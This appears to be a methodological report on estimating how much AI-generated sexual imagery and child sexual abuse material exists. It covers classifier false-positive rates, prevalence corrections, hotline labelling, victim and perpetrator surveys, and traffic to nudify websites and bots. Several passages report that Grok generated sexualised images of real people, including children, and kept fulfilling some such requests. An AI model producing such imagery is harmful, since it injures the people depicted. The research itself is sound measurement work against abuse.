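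A classifier that sounds accurate can still be wrong most of the time if the content is rare. Take one million images, of which 0.1% are abusive, and a classifier with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate:

| | Abusive | Not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or 8.7%, are correct. Counting every alarm as an abusive image would overstate the number of abusive images elevenfold. If half the images were abusive, almost 99% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

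An "error rate" therefore needs a stated denominator. In this example, 1% of harmless images trigger an alarm, but 91% of alarms are false. A company could honestly publish either figure as its error rate. EU rules on scanning private messages require the European Commission to consider the "numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)" in its reports, so it matters which ratio companies supply.

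### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If researchers know how often a classifier makes each kind of error, they can work backwards from the number of alarms. Apparent prevalence, the share of images flagged, consists of correct alarms and false ones:

Apparent prevalence = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for true prevalence gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

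True prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the classifier flags 1.094% of the images, and the formula recovers the right answer:

(0.01094 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00094 ÷ 0.94 = 0.1%

But the correction works only if the false-positive rate is known very precisely. Here are the results for the same 10,940 alarms if researchers assume slightly different rates:

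| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.006% |

A negative share is impossible. It means the assumed false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than there were alarms in total. The same problem affects survey questions about rare experiences.

Measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough requires a very large number of test images. To estimate it to within 0.1 percentage points, researchers would have to run the classifier on about 38,000 images known to be harmless, and the true prevalence could still be anywhere from zero to 0.2%. Estimating the prevalence to within 20% of its true value would take about 1.1 million harmless images, more than the whole collection contains.

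Having people check the flagged images is much easier. At 28 seconds per image, the pace of the IWF's 2023 forum study, reviewing 10,940 images would take about 85 hours. Even if the reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, they would add only about 100 images to the 950 real cases.

### The 101 images of children in the Grok sample

Without this kind of human review, CCDH's figure for children would be almost worthless. In its sample of 20,000, a false-positive rate of 0.2% would alone have produced about 40 of the 101 images, and a rate of 0.5% almost all of them. No age-estimation tool in the tests above has a rate that low.

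According to Red Hot Cyber, reviewers checked that the people in these images "were clearly minors". Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* also mentions manual review. Missed images are therefore probably a bigger concern than false alarms.

The best method tested by Kireev and colleagues identified children with 75.3% sensitivity. If CCDH's model did as well, the sample would have contained about 134 sexualised images of children, and the estimate for the whole period would rise from 23,338 to about 31,000. At 61% sensitivity, it would be about 38,000. CCDH used a different model, so these figures only illustrate the possible size of the error. CCDH also required that a person be "clearly" a child, which would exclude some older teenagers. On balance, its labelling more likely made the estimate too low than too high.

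The total also depended on whether images looked like photographs. CCDH separately estimated that Grok had made about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, according to Red Hot Cyber. If these were sexualised too, including them would bring the total to about 33,000.

### Validation samples

The reliable way to learn a classifier's error rates is to have people label a random sample of the material it was used on, including images it did not flag. Error rates measured on other material can be badly wrong.

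One detector tested by Yu and colleagues, PE-518, had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 95% on eight other collections. On the circulating images, it had 22.8% sensitivity and a 1.7% false-positive rate. If 20% of the images on a platform were AI-generated and PE-518 had the same error rates there, it would flag 5.9% of all the images. A researcher who assumed 95% sensitivity and specificity, based on the older tests, would adjust this figure to 1%, which is even further from the true 20%.

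No correction can produce a reliable estimate from a classifier that barely beats chance. Another detector in the same test, PGC, flagged 15.5% of AI images and 14.6% of real ones. With these rates, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is about 0.009, and dividing by it multiplies any error in the apparent prevalence by more than 100.

The validation sample must also be large enough. Bouchaud's team checked 100 images by hand and reported that this confirmed the model's percentages, including its estimate that 55% of images of people showed minimal attire. A share of 55% in a sample of 100 has a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points, so the check could have ruled out a large bias but not a moderate one.

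Validation also has to continue. *The Synthetic Media Shift* suggests that a sensitivity measured in 2023 would have been far too high by 2025.

### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that combines a few human labels with many machine labels. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. In its simplest form:

Estimate = share the classifier flags in the whole collection + (share people label as cases − share the classifier flags) in a random sample

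Suppose a classifier flags 12% of a million images as sexualised. People label a random 1,000 of the million and find that the classifier raised 30 false alarms and missed 10 cases. It therefore flagged 20 too many images in the sample, or 2%, so the corrected estimate is 12% − 2% = 10%.

The margin of error depends mainly on how often the classifier and the reviewers disagree. Here it is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if the researchers had used only the 1,000 human labels. Without the classifier, they would have needed about 2,270 human labels to get the same precision.

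The method helps much less when cases are rare. In the earlier example of a million images, the classifier mislabels about 1% of them, ten times the share that is abusive. Adding its labels would make the estimate less precise than using human labels alone. A later version avoids this by giving less weight to an unhelpful classifier. Even with the best possible weight, though, it would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 8%. Prediction-powered inference could therefore be very useful for estimating the share of sexualised images on an account like Grok's, but not for estimating the share of AI CSAM on a large platform, where researchers would do better to concentrate their reviews on flagged images, as in stratified sampling.

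Both the Rogan-Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference assume that the human labels are correct. That assumption is reasonable when reviewers judge whether someone is wearing a bikini, but poor when they judge whether a realistic image is AI-generated.

### How IWF analysts recognise AI images

In early 2023, analysts could often tell that an image was synthetic because the background did not line up or body parts were missing or out of proportion. By 2026, the IWF reported that its analysts no longer found such irregularities, apart from minor blurring, although complex videos with several people still had visible errors.

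Analysts can now often tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know the event never happened. This works for children whose images they have seen before, but not for an invented child or a real one they have never encountered. As a result, AI images of known victims could seem to make up a larger share of all AI images than they do.

The IWF's tagging rule requires evidence from a file's source or metadata, and that evidence is often what the people sharing an image say about it. For example, IWF's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) concerns images that forum users said they had made with Grok.

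Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt point out in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that offenders have little incentive to disclose that material is AI-generated. Some do so anyway to gain a reputation as creators on forums where others admire their work. An image clearly labelled on such a forum may lose its label when someone reposts it elsewhere, so the IWF's rule probably captures material from AI-focused communities better than material mixed in with other CSAM.

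Offenders' statements can also be false. By 2023 the police had found the first case of a perpetrator who claimed that real abuse images were AI-generated. A check against the UK's national database showed where the images had come from.

The IWF's rule is cautious, which keeps false positives low but leads to undercounting. Even a low error rate among the untagged images would matter, because AI images are a small part of the total. If just 1% of the 444,712 criminal images that the IWF did not tag as AI-generated in 2025 were AI-generated, the real number would be about 9,000, almost twice the published 4,586.

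### How labels change over time

An undercount that stayed the same every year would not distort the trend. But as images become more realistic, analysts are likely to miss more of them, while better training or tools could help them find more. Suppose analysts see 10,000 AI-generated files every year:

| | Share recognised as AI | AI files recorded | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90% | 9,000 | |
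| Year 2, images more realistic | 50% | 5,000 | −44% |
| Year 3, analysts better trained | 80% | 8,000 | +60% |

All of the apparent decline and growth comes from labelling. In reality, the two effects may partly cancel out, and nobody outside the hotline can tell which is larger.

Police figures could change in the same way. The IWF noted that, as of September 2023, the British police's training course on grading abuse images did not cover AI. Once officers learn to identify and tag AI-generated images, the number recorded should rise even if the number on seized devices does not.

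Hotlines could measure this drift by having current analysts relabel a random sample of files from each earlier year without seeing the original labels. If they found 30% more AI images in the 2024 sample than analysts had at the time, the hotline could adjust the trend. Recording why each file was tagged as AI-generated (metadata, a creator's statement, a visible flaw or a known victim) would also help, because a rise that came entirely from better metadata would then be easy to recognise.

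### Legal limits on independent tests

Kale and colleagues explain that researchers have no standard collections of CSAM for testing detectors, because possessing it is a crime. Researchers instead use substitutes such as ordinary photographs of children, explicit images of adults and fake news pictures. Detectors that are accurate on these may not be as accurate on AI-generated sexual images of children.

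Hotlines can give other organisations limited, secure access to the material. In the Concentrix audit, moderators reviewed more than half a million files at an NCMEC office over three months, which shows that this can work on a large scale.

An audit of AI labels would be harder, because reviewers often cannot tell by looking whether an image is AI-generated. The auditors would need files whose origin they already knew. They could take AI-generated images from devices seized by the police, where the software's records show how the owner made them. For images that are almost certainly not AI-generated, they could use files that hotlines had hashed before image generators became widely available in 2022. Analysts could then label a mixture of the two without knowing which was which, and the hotline could publish the analysts' sensitivity and false-positive rate without releasing any images.

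## Surveys of victims, peers and perpetrators

Surveys count people instead of files, and they can include victims who never complained to anyone. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, asked adults in ten countries about image-based sexual abuse, which covers taking, altering, stealing or sharing someone's sexual images without consent, and threatening to share them. Of those who said they had experienced this abuse, 30.9% had told nobody, and another 14.3% had confided in someone but made no formal report. Hotlines, platforms and the police could not have learned of these cases from the victims.

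But victims can't report images they don't know about. If someone makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on a phone, the colleague will answer that nothing happened. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, warn that victims may be unaware more often with deepfakes than with other image abuse. Anyone with a photograph online can become a target, and the maker may want the image only for private use or for a closed group.

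### The main surveys

Both works draw on one survey of 16,693 adults, which the polling company YouGov ran in May and June 2023. Two other large surveys cover younger people. Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection tools, questioned 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for its *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) gives the largest estimate of child victims, 1.2 million in 11 countries, from a project with ECPAT and Interpol.

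*Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) summarises a survey by Flynn and colleagues that dates from 2019, before image generators reached the public. The highest national figure comes from Spain, where the charity Save the Children reported in 2025 that one in five young adults said someone had shared AI-made nude images of them when they were under 18.

| Survey | Respondents | Recruitment | Experience | Period | Said yes |
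|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues, 2019 | 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in Australia, New Zealand and the UK | Online | Someone made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake or digitally altered image of them | – | 14.1% |
| Umbach and colleagues, 2023 | 16,693 adults in ten countries | Online panel, with quotas | The same three acts, but only for deepfake videos | Since age 18 | 2.2% |
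| Umbach and colleagues, 2023 | The same people | The same panel | Someone altered an image to show them as nude or sexual | Since age 18 | 8.0% |
| Thorn, 2024 | 724 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Online, through parents or carers | Being the victim of a deepfake nude | Ever | 6% |
| UNICEF, published 2026 | About 11,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries | National household samples | Someone turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes | Past year | Up to 4%, depending on the country |
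| Save the Children, 2025 | Young adults in Spain | – | Someone shared AI-made nude images of them | Before age 18 | About 20% |

### How wording changes the result

The 2.2% and 8.0% figures come from the same people on the same day, so the difference cannot be due to sampling. The higher figure counts everyone who said that somebody had created an image in which "their face and/or body were digitally altered" to show them as nude or sexual. That includes images made with ordinary photo-editing software. The lower figure counts only those who also said that some of the material was a video and that the video was a deepfake. It therefore excludes anyone whose photograph had been nudified but who had never appeared in a fake video.

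The gap is even wider for creation alone. 1.2% of respondents said that someone had created a deepfake video of them, and the broader question produced a figure almost seven times as high. The 2025 paper cites the 1.2% as the finding of an earlier study, so readers could easily mistake the two papers for independent measurements.

Comparing surveys from different years is even riskier. In 2019, 11.3% of the people surveyed by Flynn and colleagues said someone had created a deepfake or altered sexual image of them. The 8.0% from 2023 is lower, but the two surveys covered different countries and ages, so the difference doesn't show that the abuse became less common as AI tools spread. The 2019 result shows that many people say yes when asked about "altered" images even without modern image generators, so such a question can't measure the prevalence of AI-generated imagery.

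The Spanish figure is hard to reconcile with the ten-country survey, which included Spain. In that survey, no more than 2.6% of respondents in any country reported any one type of victimisation involving deepfake videos. Save the Children's respondents were younger, answered two years later and could count still images, all of which would raise the figure. But 97% of them said they had experienced some form of online sexual violence as children, which suggests that the questions were very broad, the sample was unusual, or both.

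Some high percentages are shares of victims, not of the whole population. Kale and colleagues cite an Australian survey by Wolbers and colleagues (2025) in which 41% of young victims of sexual extortion said the material used to blackmail them had been digitally manipulated. If one in ten young people had been victims of such extortion, that 41% would be about 4% of all young people. Kale and colleagues also cite a Thorn survey in which 13% of American extortion victims said the perpetrator had used AI. The American figure may be lower partly because it excludes manipulation done without AI.

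Surveys also differ in the period they ask about. If 2% of teenagers became victims for the first time each year, about 6% would have been victims at some point after three years. The abuse could therefore be more common in the country with the highest past-year rate in UNICEF's study, 4%, than in the United States, where Thorn found that 6% had ever experienced it.

### The estimate of 1.2 million children

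Researchers interviewed around 1,000 children per country to estimate the percentage whose images had been manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. They then multiplied each national percentage by the estimated number of children in that country who use the internet. UNICEF's statement that at least 1.2 million children "disclosed" such manipulation is therefore inaccurate, because the figure is an extrapolation from the interviews.

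The sampling is the best of any survey in the table. The researchers sampled households rather than using volunteers from an online panel, and the samples covered 91% to 100% of each country. The weakness is that few children answered yes, only about 40 in a country where the rate was 1 in 25. The margin of error for that rate is at least 1.2 percentage points (2.8% to 5.2%), and it would be wider if interviewers visited groups of neighbouring homes, as is usual in household surveys.

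A few answers can change the estimate most in countries with many children. Suppose a country has 20 million children who use the internet, and 10 of the 1,000 surveyed report being victims. Each child surveyed represents 20,000, so the estimate is 200,000 victims. Five more positive answers would add 100,000. If one or two populous countries account for much of the 1.2 million, the total could depend on the answers of a few dozen children. UNICEF's statement gives no margin of error for the total.

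The statement also compares 1 in 25 to one child in a typical classroom, but 1 in 25 is the rate in the worst-affected countries, not the average across all 11. The words "at least" are justified only if the victims who did not know or did not say outnumber the children who said yes by mistake.

### Why surveys exaggerate rare events

David Hemenway, a health economist at Harvard, made the classic argument about such mistakes in 1997, when he criticised a survey-based estimate that Americans used guns in self-defence 2.5 million times a year. As with classifiers, false alarms outweigh missed cases when the thing being counted is rare, because many more people can mistakenly say yes than can mistakenly say no. He gave the example of a 1994 telephone poll in which 0.6% of respondents said they had been in contact with aliens, equivalent to more than a million Americans when extrapolated to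 the whole country.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 people are victims of synthetic intimate imagery, that 90% of victims say so, and that 98% of everyone else correctly answers no:

| | Victims | Not victims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Say no | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The survey would report a rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the people it counted as victims would not be victims. The two kinds of error would cancel out only if about one non-victim in a thousand wrongly said yes. Probably no survey of the general public could achieve an error rate that low.

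The same errors can make a real increase look smaller. If the true rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the reported rate would rise by less than a third, from 2.9% to 3.8%.

Respondents can wrongly answer yes for many reasons. Some misread the question, and some misremember an event from two years ago as happening in the past year. Others may believe a blackmailer who falsely claims to have a fake image. A victim whose real photograph was leaked might also answer yes in a survey about deepfakes, because victims seldom know what software the perpetrator used.

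### Careless answers in online panels

Some people on online panels hardly read the questions. YouGov and Prolific, the company that recruited the respondents for Sippy and colleagues, pay volunteers to answer surveys, which gives some of them a reason to rush. In a 2022 experiment by the Pew Research Center, 12% of adults under 30 in an opt-in sample claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share is practically zero. In surveys on image abuse, reported rates are also highest among young adults. In the ten-country survey, about 33% of people under 35 reported some form of image-based abuse, compared with 13% to 14% of those aged 50 or over. Younger people take and share more intimate pictures, so most of this difference may be real, but careless answers would produce a similar pattern.

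YouGov removed bots and people who answered too fast, and staff read the free-text answers, but some false answers seem to have remained. The researchers asked people who had reported abuse to describe its effects and what they did about it. Umbach and colleagues mention discarding irrelevant replies such as "I have not experienced any of the above", which apparently came from people who had just ticked a box saying they had. The researchers don't say how many such replies they received, so we know only that false positives occurred, not how common they were.

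Some answers in Thorn's survey also look unreliable. Among boys aged 13 to 17, 10%, or about 37, said they had used a particular adults-only dating app for gay and bisexual men. Only 77 of the 724 teenagers surveyed, girls included, identified as LGBTQ+. Some boys may have opened the app out of curiosity or kept their sexuality private, but others probably ticked boxes carelessly or as a joke. Thorn points out that the rates of dating app use match those in its earlier surveys, but this is only weak reassurance, because teenagers probably joked in those surveys too.

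Thorn's 6% represents about 43 teenagers. If 2% of the teenagers who were not victims said yes by mistake, those mistaken answers would account for about a third of the 43.

Careless answers might also help explain why more men than women report being victims. In the ten-country survey, 9.4% of men and 6.6% of women said someone had made an altered sexual image of them, and 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said so of deepfake videos. Yet women are the great majority of people in the sexual deepfakes found online, and 81% of those shown in minimal attire in AI Forensics' collection of Grok images. Umbach and colleagues suggest that blackmailers target men more often and may never post the images, and that many of the women in online deepfakes are actresses and musicians, who seldom take part in surveys. Both explanations are plausible, but if men are also more likely to click through a survey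 without reading it, careless answers account for part of the difference. The published results aren't enough to work out how much.

Surveys of victims could measure false reports directly by including an experience that nobody could have had. Sippy and colleagues did something similar when they asked British adults whether they had seen certain political deepfakes, including several that the researchers had made up. They used the share of people who claimed to have seen the invented ones as an estimate of false recall, and subtracted it. If 2% of respondents to a victim survey claimed the impossible experience, a reported victimisation rate of 2% would be very weak evidence of real victimisation.

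### Victims who stay silent or never find out

Shame, by contrast, lowers the figures. In the ten-country survey, between 0.9% of respondents (in Australia and the Netherlands) and 3.0% (in the United States) answered "prefer not to say" to every question about victimisation. The researchers kept them in the total, which in effect counts them as non-victims. The US figure is higher than the share of all respondents who reported being victims of deepfake videos.

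Children may be even more reluctant to answer. In a 2023 Thorn survey of 1,040 minors, 11% said they believed friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children, and another 10% preferred not to say. Thorn recruited the teenagers for its 2024 survey through parents or carers, who had to give consent. A teenager whose parents don't know about an image might deny it in case the parents see the answers. Thorn tried to reduce this fear by reminding respondents that their answers were anonymous and that they were not to blame.

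Victims' lack of awareness could be a much bigger problem than shame, and better survey questions can't solve it. The table applies the Rogan-Gladen correction from the previous section to the 2.2% figure for deepfake videos. It shows what the true rate would be under different assumptions about the share of victims who know about the video and say so in the survey, and the share of non-victims who say yes by mistake.

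| | No false yes answers | 1% say yes wrongly | 2% say yes wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of victims say yes | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 30% of victims say yes | 7.3% | 4.1% | 0.7% |

The published interval of 1.8% to 2.6% accounts only for chance variation in who took part. Under fairly ordinary assumptions about errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to more than 7%. Hemenway showed that a survey can greatly exaggerate how common a rare experience is, but this one may not have, because most victims of a secret act may not know it happened.

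### Why "one in eight knows someone" is not a victimisation rate

Thorn's most quoted finding, from *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025), is that one in eight teenagers personally knows a victim. The survey asked respondents whether they knew anyone, "not including yourself", who had been the subject of a deepfake nude while under 18, so the figure does not measure how many respondents were victims themselves. Among teenagers, 10% knew someone whose image had been used to create one, 11% knew someone who had found out that others were sharing one, and 12% knew someone in at least one of these situations.

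Questions about other people are less embarrassing to answer, but many respondents can have the same victim in mind. In a hypothetical group of 100 schools with 1,000 pupils each, 12 schools have one victim each, and everyone at those schools hears about it. About 12% of all pupils then know a victim, although 12 in 100,000, or 0.012%, are victims. If each victim instead told one friend, and no friend heard from two victims, 12% of pupils would have to be victims for 12% to know one. The same survey result can therefore occur with victimisation rates that differ by a factor of 1,000.

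The peer question is still useful as a check on the other results. Suppose each teenager has 20 friends who would tell them about such an image. If 6% of teenagers were victims, spread evenly across the country, the share who knew at least one would be:

1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71%

Thorn found 12%, which under the same assumptions corresponds to a victimisation rate of about 0.6%. The gap between this and the 6% may exist because victims are concentrated in certain schools or groups of friends, because most of them tell nobody, or because false positives inflated the 6%. All three are probably true to some extent, but the survey can't separate them.

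Small changes in how surveys ask about peers can also affect the results. In 2023, 11% of minors believed that friends or classmates had made AI nudes of other children. In 2024, 7% of teenagers said they personally knew someone who had created a deepfake nude of another minor. The lower figure is not good evidence of a decline, because respondents are less likely to count rumours when asked whom they "personally know" than when asked what they "believe", and the earlier survey included children as young as nine.

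### American schools

Pfefferkorn concluded in 2025 that the prevalence of AI CSAM in US schools was unclear, though apparently "not overwhelmingly high". It was unclear even though schools should be among the easier places to find victims, because pupils see each other every day and staff have to deal with the consequences. Of the 52 people interviewed, some had never heard of pupils nudifying photographs of each other, while others believed it was common. Pfefferkorn could find no pattern in who held which view.

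The interviews are weak evidence about how often these incidents happen. They included eight groups that provide online safety training for schools but only one teacher, and the researchers could not interview any school leaders. Pfefferkorn also found news reports of incidents in many states, which could mean the problem was widespread, but the number of known incidents was very small for a country with more than 54 million schoolchildren.

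If Thorn's 6% applied evenly across schools, a high school with 1,000 pupils would have about 60 victims. Staff there would probably have heard of at least one case, although some victims don't know the images exist, others tell no one, and the person who made the image may not attend the school. Pfefferkorn adds that schools may deal with incidents internally, and that privacy laws lead them to withhold details from researchers.

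Pfefferkorn calls for research on how many schools have had incidents and how many minors have been victims. The second figure cannot be inferred from the first. If half of all schools had dealt with at least one case, there could be anything from one victim per affected school to several in every class. A good study would survey pupils in a random sample of schools and separately ask staff about known incidents. Comparing the answers would show what share of cases schools never hear about.

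### People who admit making deepfakes

Surveys of perpetrators could in principle reveal images that victims never discover. In the ten-country survey, 1.8% of adults admitted making, sharing or threatening to share a sexual deepfake video, and 1.0% admitted making one. The researchers also asked the 28.1% of respondents who knew at least a little about deepfake pornography whether they had created any of ordinary people. Those who said they had made up 0.6% of all respondents. Limiting the question to people who know about the subject makes sense for perpetrators, who presumably know what they did, but would work poorly for victims.

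The 8% in the full title of Sippy and colleagues' paper is the share of 1,403 British adults who said in 2024 that they had ever created a deepfake for "entertainment, educational or any other purposes", including by swapping faces in a photo or cloning a voice. Somebody who put a friend's face on a film character would count. Using the 8% as the share of people who make sexual deepfakes would give a figure eight times the 1.0% who admitted making them in the ten-country survey.

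Perpetrators have reason to lie, particularly where making such images is a crime. But so few people admit to it that Hemenway's problem also applies, and careless respondents could easily account for a rate of 1%. Researchers could check for this by counting the people who claimed to be both victims and perpetrators of everything on the list. Some overlap would be genuine, but a large group who ticked every box would be suspicious.

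List experiments let researchers ask about a crime without making anyone confess. They give half the respondents four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and ask only how many are true. The other half see the same four plus "I have made a fake nude image of someone". If the first group averages 1.50 true statements and the second 1.52, about 2% of people have made such an image, but nobody can tell which ones.

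The surveys described here all used direct questions, and there was little practical alternative for something this rare. In a list experiment, respondents report only how many statements on a list are true of them. If that number typically varies by about one from person to person, a list experiment with all 16,693 respondents would have a margin of error of 3 percentage points. A direct question about an experience with a true rate of 1% would have a margin of about 0.15 points. The list experiment would protect the privacy of respondents who answered honestly, but it could not distinguish a rate of 1% from zero.

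### Requests to Report Remove

Victims who ask for help are another source of information, though they are a self-selected group. In the UK, under-18s can use Report Remove, which the IWF and the children's helpline Childline launched in June 2021, according to the IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*.

In the first half of 2026, children sent in 420 reports that included imagery they believed was faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 contained criminal imagery, up from 221 of the 397.

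| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change in monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with suspected fakes | 397 | 420 | 33 to 70 |
| Of these, confirmed as criminal | 221 | 268 | 18 to 45 |
| Share confirmed | 56% | 64% | |

The monthly average more than doubled, and the share that analysts confirmed rose too, so a wave of mistaken reports can't explain the increase. But the analysts confirmed only that the imagery was illegal. The child judges whether it was faked, and the option covers any kind of editing, not just AI. A child who is ashamed of sending a real picture might also say it is fake.

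Children have only been able to mark images as faked since 2025. If the option appeared partway through the year, or if few children noticed it at first, the 2025 count is too low and the increase is exaggerated.

Publicity and overall demand also affect the numbers. Report Remove received 1,894 reports of all kinds in 2025, 66% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026). IWF's *Think Before You Share Wins Two Major Sector Awards* links an awareness campaign's awards to a 77% rise in young people's reports.

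The share of reports that involve suspected fakes would be a better measure, because it would not rise simply from more children using the service. It was 21% in 2025. If it had stayed at 21% in the first half of 2026, Report Remove would have received about 2,000 reports in those six months, more than in all of 2025. The share therefore probably grew, though total demand was also rising fast. Reports of sexual extortion in 2026 had already passed the 2025 total, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

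According to that page, 95% of the extortion reports also involved boys. This fits Umbach and colleagues' suggestion that male victims of blackmail are largely absent from online collections of deepfakes. It also means that Report Remove may provide little information about girls whose classmates nudify their photographs, especially if those girls tell a teacher or tell nobody.

The UK has roughly five million people aged 12 to 17. If even 1% of them became victims of a sexual deepfake in a year, that would be 50,000 children, more than 100 times the number of suspected-fake reports the service received in 2025.

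## Indirect measures from websites, apps and model downloads

If someone nudifies a colleague's photograph and never shows it to anyone, hotlines, platforms and victim surveys will all miss it. But that person had to use a tool, and tools leave public traces. Researchers therefore count visits, links, downloads or posts as proxies, which are measurable things that they expect to rise and fall with the number of images. A proxy needs a conversion before it becomes a number of images:

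Images = events counted × share of events that lead to abusive images × images per such event

Dividing the result by the average number of images per victim gives a number of victims. Researchers can usually measure only the first term.

| Proxy | Needed to estimate images | Also needed to estimate victims |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to nudify websites | Share of visits that produce an abusive image, images per such visit | Images per victim |
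| Referral links | Visits per link, then the same as for visits | Images per victim |
| Bot users | Share who make abusive images, images per user | Images per victim |
| App downloads | Share of downloads used for abuse, images per download | Images per victim |
| Models of a particular person | Share of downloads used for sexual images, images per download | Number of different people depicted |
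| Videos on one site | Videos on all other sites, minus copies | Number of different people depicted |

Most of these proxies also combine AI CSAM with imagery of adults, because a visit looks the same whether the user uploads a photograph of a child or an adult.

### Visits to nudify websites

The broadest recent count comes from *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by ISD, a think tank that studies online abuse. ISD found 181 websites where users could upload a photograph of a real person and get a sexualised version. Together the sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026. The ten largest received 161 million visits from December to February.

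The number of unique visitors can be higher than the number of people who visited. If ISD added up the figures for each site, someone who tried five sites in a month was counted five times. Someone who uses a phone and a laptop may be counted twice on the same site, and some visitors may be automated programs. If the average person appeared twice in the total, the 40.1 million visitors would be about 20 million people. Many of them probably return in later months, so adding up twelve monthly figures would greatly overstate the number of people who visit in a year.

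The traffic figures are also estimates. ISD took them from the analytics company SimilarWeb and describes them as "modelled approximations" that indicate scale, not precise counts. ISD gives no margin of error and had no data for 21 of the 181 sites. If the total were wrong by up to 30% either way, the true figure would be between 28 and 52 million.

ISD compares its count with one from 2023 by Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. Graphika found 34 providers with more than 24 million unique visitors in one month. ISD's visitor total is two-thirds higher, but its list of 181 sites is more than five times as long. Average traffic per site, excluding sites without data, fell from about 700,000 visitors to 250,000. The market has probably grown, but ISD may also have found small sites that Graphika missed. Between these two counts, Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions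 and make millions*, reviewed 85 sites by hand in 2025. As with the IWF's counts, a list can grow from 34 to 85 to 181 because there are more sites or because researchers searched harder.

### From visits to images and victims

The table converts the 161 million visits into numbers of images and victims under three sets of assumptions. All the inputs except the visits are invented.

| | Low | Middle | High |
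|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in three months | 161 million | 161 million | 161 million |
| Share of visits in which the user makes an image | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Images per such visit | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Share that are sexual images of a real person without consent | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Abusive images | 4 million | 77 million | 382 million |
| Images per victim | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Victims | 400,000 | 15 million | 191 million |

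These assumptions are all plausible. Sites typically give new users one to five free images, according to ISD, so one to five per visit is a reasonable guess. ISD's list also includes face-swap and photo-editing sites that people can use for harmless purposes. Yet the highest estimate of images is 95 times the lowest, and the highest estimate of victims is almost 500 times the lowest. A 30% error in the traffic data matters little by comparison.

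Better estimates would require data on what visitors do, which outsiders can't easily get. ISD's researchers did not generate any images, partly because uploads might help to train the tools and payments would have gone to the operators. Police who seize a nudify site's servers could use the operators' logs to calculate the number of images generated per visit, and publish that figure without releasing any images.

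Revenue is a better proxy than traffic, because people who buy credits usually intend to make images. ISD found typical prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per image. A site that sold $1 million of credits would therefore have sold enough for 2 to 10 million images, a fivefold range instead of a 95-fold one. The calculation leaves out free images and includes credits that buyers never used. It also requires reliable revenue figures, and Lakatos believed in 2025 that his team's estimate of the websites' revenue was the first.

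### Links, requests and bots

Graphika also reported in 2023 that spam on social media containing referral links to these services had risen by more than 2,000% since the start of that year. A referral link identifies the person who posted it, so the service can pay them for bringing in customers. An article published by USENIX, a computing association, describes affiliate programmes that pay commissions of up to 50%. If a service raises its commission, people may post many more links without attracting more users. ISD found that 3,674 accounts had promoted one tool, many of which had posted identical messages at the same time.

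Social media brought in only 3.6% of visits to the ten largest sites in ISD's study. More than half were direct visits, where the user typed the address or had saved it. Some of those users may first have seen a link on social media, but a 2,000% rise in links does not imply a 2,000% rise in visits, let alone in images.

The count of links depends on the list of names that researchers search for. For *It Takes a Forum* (2026), one researcher read 400 posts on a discussion site and extracted the names of 53 nudify apps. The team then used those names to filter links in a larger collection. This method is sensible, but it misses apps that appear under new names after the list is complete, so the undercount will grow if researchers keep using the same list.

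Requests for images can continue after a tool stops producing them. ISD counted more than 33,000 posts from February 2026 and more than 15,000 from March that asked Grok to change a woman's appearance. Grok seemed by then to have stopped complying, although Fontana and colleagues' sample shows that it still fulfilled some requests in those months. Assuming one image per request would therefore have led to a large overestimate of the number of images.

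Other services run as bots, automated accounts in messaging apps that return a nudified picture when a user sends a photograph. Keyword searches for these bots also return many irrelevant accounts. ISD started with 901 possible channels, groups and bots on one messaging app and kept only 148 after checking them. Operators tell users where to find a backup in case a bot is removed, so adding up users across bots can count the same people twice. If all 100,000 users of a removed bot move to its replacement, the total for the two bots is 200,000.

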